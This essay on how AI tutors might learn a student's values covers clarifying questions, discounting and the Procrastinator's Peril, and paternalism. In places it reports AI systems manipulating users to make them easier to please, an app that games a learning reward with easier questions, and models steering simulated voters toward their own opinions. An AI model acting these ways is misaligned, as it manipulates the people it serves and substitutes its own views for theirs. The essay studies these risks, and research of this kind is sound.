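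### When to ask

A system that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to find out. Researchers formalise this as an *assistance game*, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as a game in which a person and an assistant pursue the same reward function but the assistant can't observe it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give such an assistant a rule for asking questions. It asks if

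expected value of acting after the reply − cost to the person of the question and reply > value of acting now

Suppose the student has been stuck for two minutes, and the tutor assigns equal probability to the cost and intrinsic readings. A hint and silence are each worth 6 on average. If the student told the tutor which reading was right, it could choose the better action, worth 5 in one case and 9 in the other, for an average of 7. Asking her is therefore worthwhile if the burden on her is less than 1. After twenty minutes, asking is worth nothing because the tutor would give a hint whatever she replied.

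In tests on household tasks with simulated users, this method satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of a user's preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, reasoning models without such a rule generally asked for clarification less often when they reasoned for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have yet to test the method on real users.

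Their rule also accounts for people's ability to correct a mistake afterwards, which may make a question unnecessary. This favours hints for the tutor, because it can still give a student the answer five minutes later if she needs it, but it can't take back an answer she has already read.

As Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge, the rule looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer stays useful. If the tutor is already 90 per cent sure of the cost reading, asking gains only 0.2 tonight. If the question places a burden of 0.5 on her, the tutor won't ask it. But if the same situation comes up on fifty evenings, her reply is worth 10, as long as the tutor remembers it.

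### What current tutors do

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that more than half of a chatbot's responses to students contained a complete solution, and another 40 per cent contained a detailed explanation. Hints, prompts and minimal replies together made up less than 5 per cent.

Rewarding learning doesn't automatically fix this. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained tutors on conversations with a simulated student, which then took a test on a similar problem. They hid the tutor's messages during the test, so the student could use only its own notes. A small tutor rewarded only for improving the test results still gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations. When they also penalised it for false statements and for giving away the solution, the figure fell to 31 per cent. The simulated student improved about as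 much either way, so rewarding improvement alone did not discourage the tutor from giving away the solution.

The simulated student was a language model, and Macina and colleagues note that it lacks a human's working memory and feelings. The Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot did worse in their exam, so a simulation may miss why a hint is better for people than an answer.

The largest trained tutor never asked the student to work alone. Teachers ask this because it helps students with later problems. But each training conversation ended after one problem, so the tutor got no reward for that later benefit and had no way to learn when holding back help would be useful.

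### The Procrastinator's Peril

A system also needs memory to combine goals whose rewards arrive at different speeds. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day a person either works or plays. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because she cares mostly about playing today. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later. She adds the discounted rewards together. From the first day, her options look like this:

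| | Playing | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tomorrow | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| The day after | 0.125 | 0.243 |

So she plans to play today and work from tomorrow on. This plan is worth 3.20, more than working every day (3.00) or playing for two days first (3.18). But the next day, playing is again worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so she makes the same plan and plays again. She ends up playing every day, which was worth 1.00 when judged on the first day, the least of the four plans.

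Each goal has an exponential discount function, so someone with only one goal would never change her mind. The postponement comes from adding the functions together.

Every day in the example offers the same two choices, so a rule based only on today's situation has to treat every day alike. The best plan treats the first day differently, so to follow it she has to know that her day of play is over. Researchers call a reward *Markovian* if it depends only on the present state and action, and Pitis concludes that the combined reward cannot be Markovian.

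The general proof uses four conditions. The combined preferences should follow the usual rules for choice under uncertainty. What the person wants today for tomorrow should match what she will want tomorrow. If two plans are equally good for every goal, the combination should rank them equally. The method should also work for any set of goals and give each one some weight. No Markovian combination meets all four conditions when discount factors can differ. Roughly, if two plans are equally good for play but not for work, the choice between them depends only on work, so the combination has to discount as work does. The same argument with plans that are equally good for work shows that it also has to discount as play does, which is possible only if the two discount factors are equal.

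The remedy requires the system to store only one weight for each goal, not a full history. Both weights start at 1. After each day, the system multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. On the second day, playing is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. These are the same values she gave them on the first day, and she works because working is worth more. Pitis leaves open how fast the combined objective should discount overall, and calls this a question about what ought to count.

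In this example, the memory is only a count of days. The student's tutor would have to remember more, such as how much of the work she did herself, because the certificate doesn't show this.

### Which evidence shows what she values

A system could look for the student's values in her choices, her attitudes (such as desires, intentions and beliefs about what is good), the values that her brain computes, or her innate reward function. Butlin lists these options and judges each by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the student.

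Choices are the easiest evidence of people's values to collect, but they can be misleading. Sotala describes a game in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. A system that learned only from their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the broader assumption that even correctly inferred preferences would adequately represent people's values.

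Considered judgements would handle the treats better, since the children could say which tray they wanted. The student could also reject her own evenings out. But she makes few such judgements, and in September she knows little about life as a doctor. Kanwal and Tran would rule out any course of action that she would reject too strongly by the end. This could catch a plan she comes to regret, but on its own it wouldn't stop a tutor that had lowered her hopes, because she would be content by then. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation.

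Sotala proposes learning the brain's value function. In this account, people form concepts that group together situations in which they have been rewarded. Those concepts acquire a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and people come to value them for their own sake. A system would first map what rewards a person and which concepts have taken on feelings as a result, and then use this map to rank outcomes. The account fits the case of a student who has come to like studying after years of praise. It also gives a way to test whether a value is intrinsic, by asking whether it would keep its appeal if the original reward stopped.

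However, a value function combines means and ends, so a system that skipped this test would repeat the error that Marklund and colleagues describe. Sotala also admits that the account doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, as the student does when she goes out. The account would also allow an AI to nudge people towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, if their present values permitted it. For example, a student who had vaguely agreed to "be more relaxed" might have permitted the tutor to talk her out of her ambitions.

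Butlin treats innate reward functions as people's most fundamental values, because people learn all their other values from them and would have learned different ones in different circumstances. Food and some kinds of social contact are innately rewarding, while people have to learn to value books or particular friends. If social rewards require real friendships, a life full of innate reward would include good relationships, enough food and little physical pain.

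Achievement, knowledge and excellence are among the things most likely to be missing from a high-reward life. But people seem to have an innate motive to learn, explore and reach goals. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, a high-reward life would include gaining knowledge and skill, and other innate rewards might add achievement.

This reply helps only if the reward depends on real progress. Butlin notes that, on one view, the learner is a part of the mind that receives reward signals, so brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. A more ordinary example is an app that gives the student steadily easier questions and congratulates her on her improvement. If she only has to feel that she is improving to get the reward, the app would score as well as a good teacher. Butlin also cautions that the relation between reward and pleasure is uncertain, and that people may have several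 reward functions or none.

The student's tutor needs more than one source of information about her. Her choices can reveal how she discounts delayed rewards, her judgements show what she thinks of those choices, and her feelings may show whether she has come to like the work. When these sources conflict, the tutor has a good reason to ask her about it.

### The planner and the one who is tempted

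Even a tutor that knew exactly what the student wanted in September and in May would have to decide which preference to act on. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) considers a person who, like the procrastinator, discounts short-term pleasures quickly and long-term goals slowly, and describes three ways to make her consistent.

One option is to freeze her objective as it stands today. In the Peril, that means playing once and then working forever. Ten days from now, the frozen objective gives work about 357 times as much weight as play, so the system in effect disregards her enjoyment of playing. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's post, defends freezing on the grounds that anyone who designs an agent now should want it to pursue what they want now. That is sound advice for today's designer, but the same person could use the argument next month to build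 a different agent.

Another option is to give both rewards the same discount factor. But with a factor of 0.9, playing forever is worth 5 and working forever only 3, so she should never work. Armstrong objects that this gives short-term pleasures far more weight in her long-term plans than they had before.

The third approach starts from how she describes her own behaviour. If she regards playing as a sin, the system removes it. If she sees it as a quirk, the system keeps about as much play as she has now, and if she sees it as an indulgence, slightly less. The system then looks for a consistent objective that produces this kind of life more efficiently. This seems closest to how people think about their weaknesses. But the procrastinator plays every day, so a system that kept her usual amount of play would keep her procrastinating. It would have to rely on her judgement of how she ought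 to live, and decide when to ask her.

Pitis objects that freezing the original plan amounts to a dictatorship of the first period, and suggests a compromise in which that plan's influence fades. In one version of the Peril, the person gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. If each day's plan keeps 98 per cent of its influence the next day, she plays once, works for 50 days, and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.198 out of a possible 3.200, and her later selves don't have to work forever.

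*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible objectives for an assistant whose user changes. In its example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her some. An assistant that always serves her first wishes can never adapt when she changes her mind for good reasons. One that serves her wishes at each moment has an incentive to make her easier to please. If only her final judgment counts, the assistant is free to change her before she makes it.

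Fulfilling a person's early wishes can also turn out badly for them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that helped him become one would make him miserable. The student might likewise pass her exam, become a doctor and dislike the work.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that an assistant can avoid choosing between selves by doing only what every possible version of the person would find at least as good as its doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it should choose one that can't be improved on for one version without making things worse for another. For the student after twenty minutes, using the true figures, the planner values the answer at 3, the hint at 5 and silence at −1. The tempted student, who gives later benefits half weight, values them at 2.5,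 2 and −2. Both prefer either kind of help to silence, so the rule excludes silence, but it allows both the answer and the hint. In some of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the selves disagree so much that only doing nothing passes. The researchers doubt that any rule can settle the matter in general, though they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

### The long view and paternalism

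The case for siding with the planner is that she considers all the evenings, while the tempted student gives extra weight to one. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* argues that developers should aim explicitly at people's long-term well-being, including their relationships, emotional health, control over their own lives and ability to think. *Desiderata for a model of human values* adds that an AI that could predict how our values will change could warn us about things we would later regret.

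On the other hand, a student planning in September can easily promise a thousand evenings of study, because her later self, in a sense someone else, will have to give them up. And if a system may, for her own good, overrule what she says, somebody has to decide what that good is. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether this should be the individual, a community, an AI company or a democratic institution, and when resisting someone's stated wishes becomes an unjustified limit on their liberty.

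Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this worry in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They had language models, including GPT-4o, predict how 100 invented American voters would vote on various policies. They then had the models estimate how each policy would affect each voter over the short and long term, and vote accordingly. On issues that divide experts, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards each model's own opinion. With GPT-4o, agreement with that opinion rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Across the models, support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

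On issues where experts largely agree, taking the long view brought votes closer to expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent. But the models already agreed with the experts on all these issues, so here too the votes moved towards the model's own opinion. Fulay and colleagues used older models and simulated voters, so the size of the effect may differ today. The risk is still plausible, because a system that estimates someone's long-term interests has to fill gaps in its knowledge, and it may fill them with its own opinions.

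*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve people's well-being, responds to the charge of paternalism by proposing that people choose how much an AI pushes back, see a short reason when it does, and be able to overrule it. It recommends that developers collect data on long-term outcomes only from people who opt in, and as little of it as possible. It also argues that training systems to keep people engaged isn't neutral, since these systems already influence people's lives in ways that nobody checks.

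These safeguards would work well for a student who has misjudged how much she learns from answers, because the tutor could tell her about the trials and let her decide. They work less well if she is tempted. If she can switch from hints to answers with one click, the setting she chose in September won't stop her in May. If she has to wait until the next morning, it might stop her, but only because she can't overrule it immediately. She could choose that delay herself in September, as the savers in the Philippines chose an account they couldn't withdraw from.

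Trials in real classrooms give the tutor good grounds for recommending hints. It has no comparable evidence on whether the student's exam matters more than an evening with her friends, so any advice it gives her on that may reflect its own opinions, as the votes did.

*Position* concedes that letting people choose doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels still steer them, and it recommends auditing these too. For example, the company decides whether a student who never opens the settings gets hints or answers.
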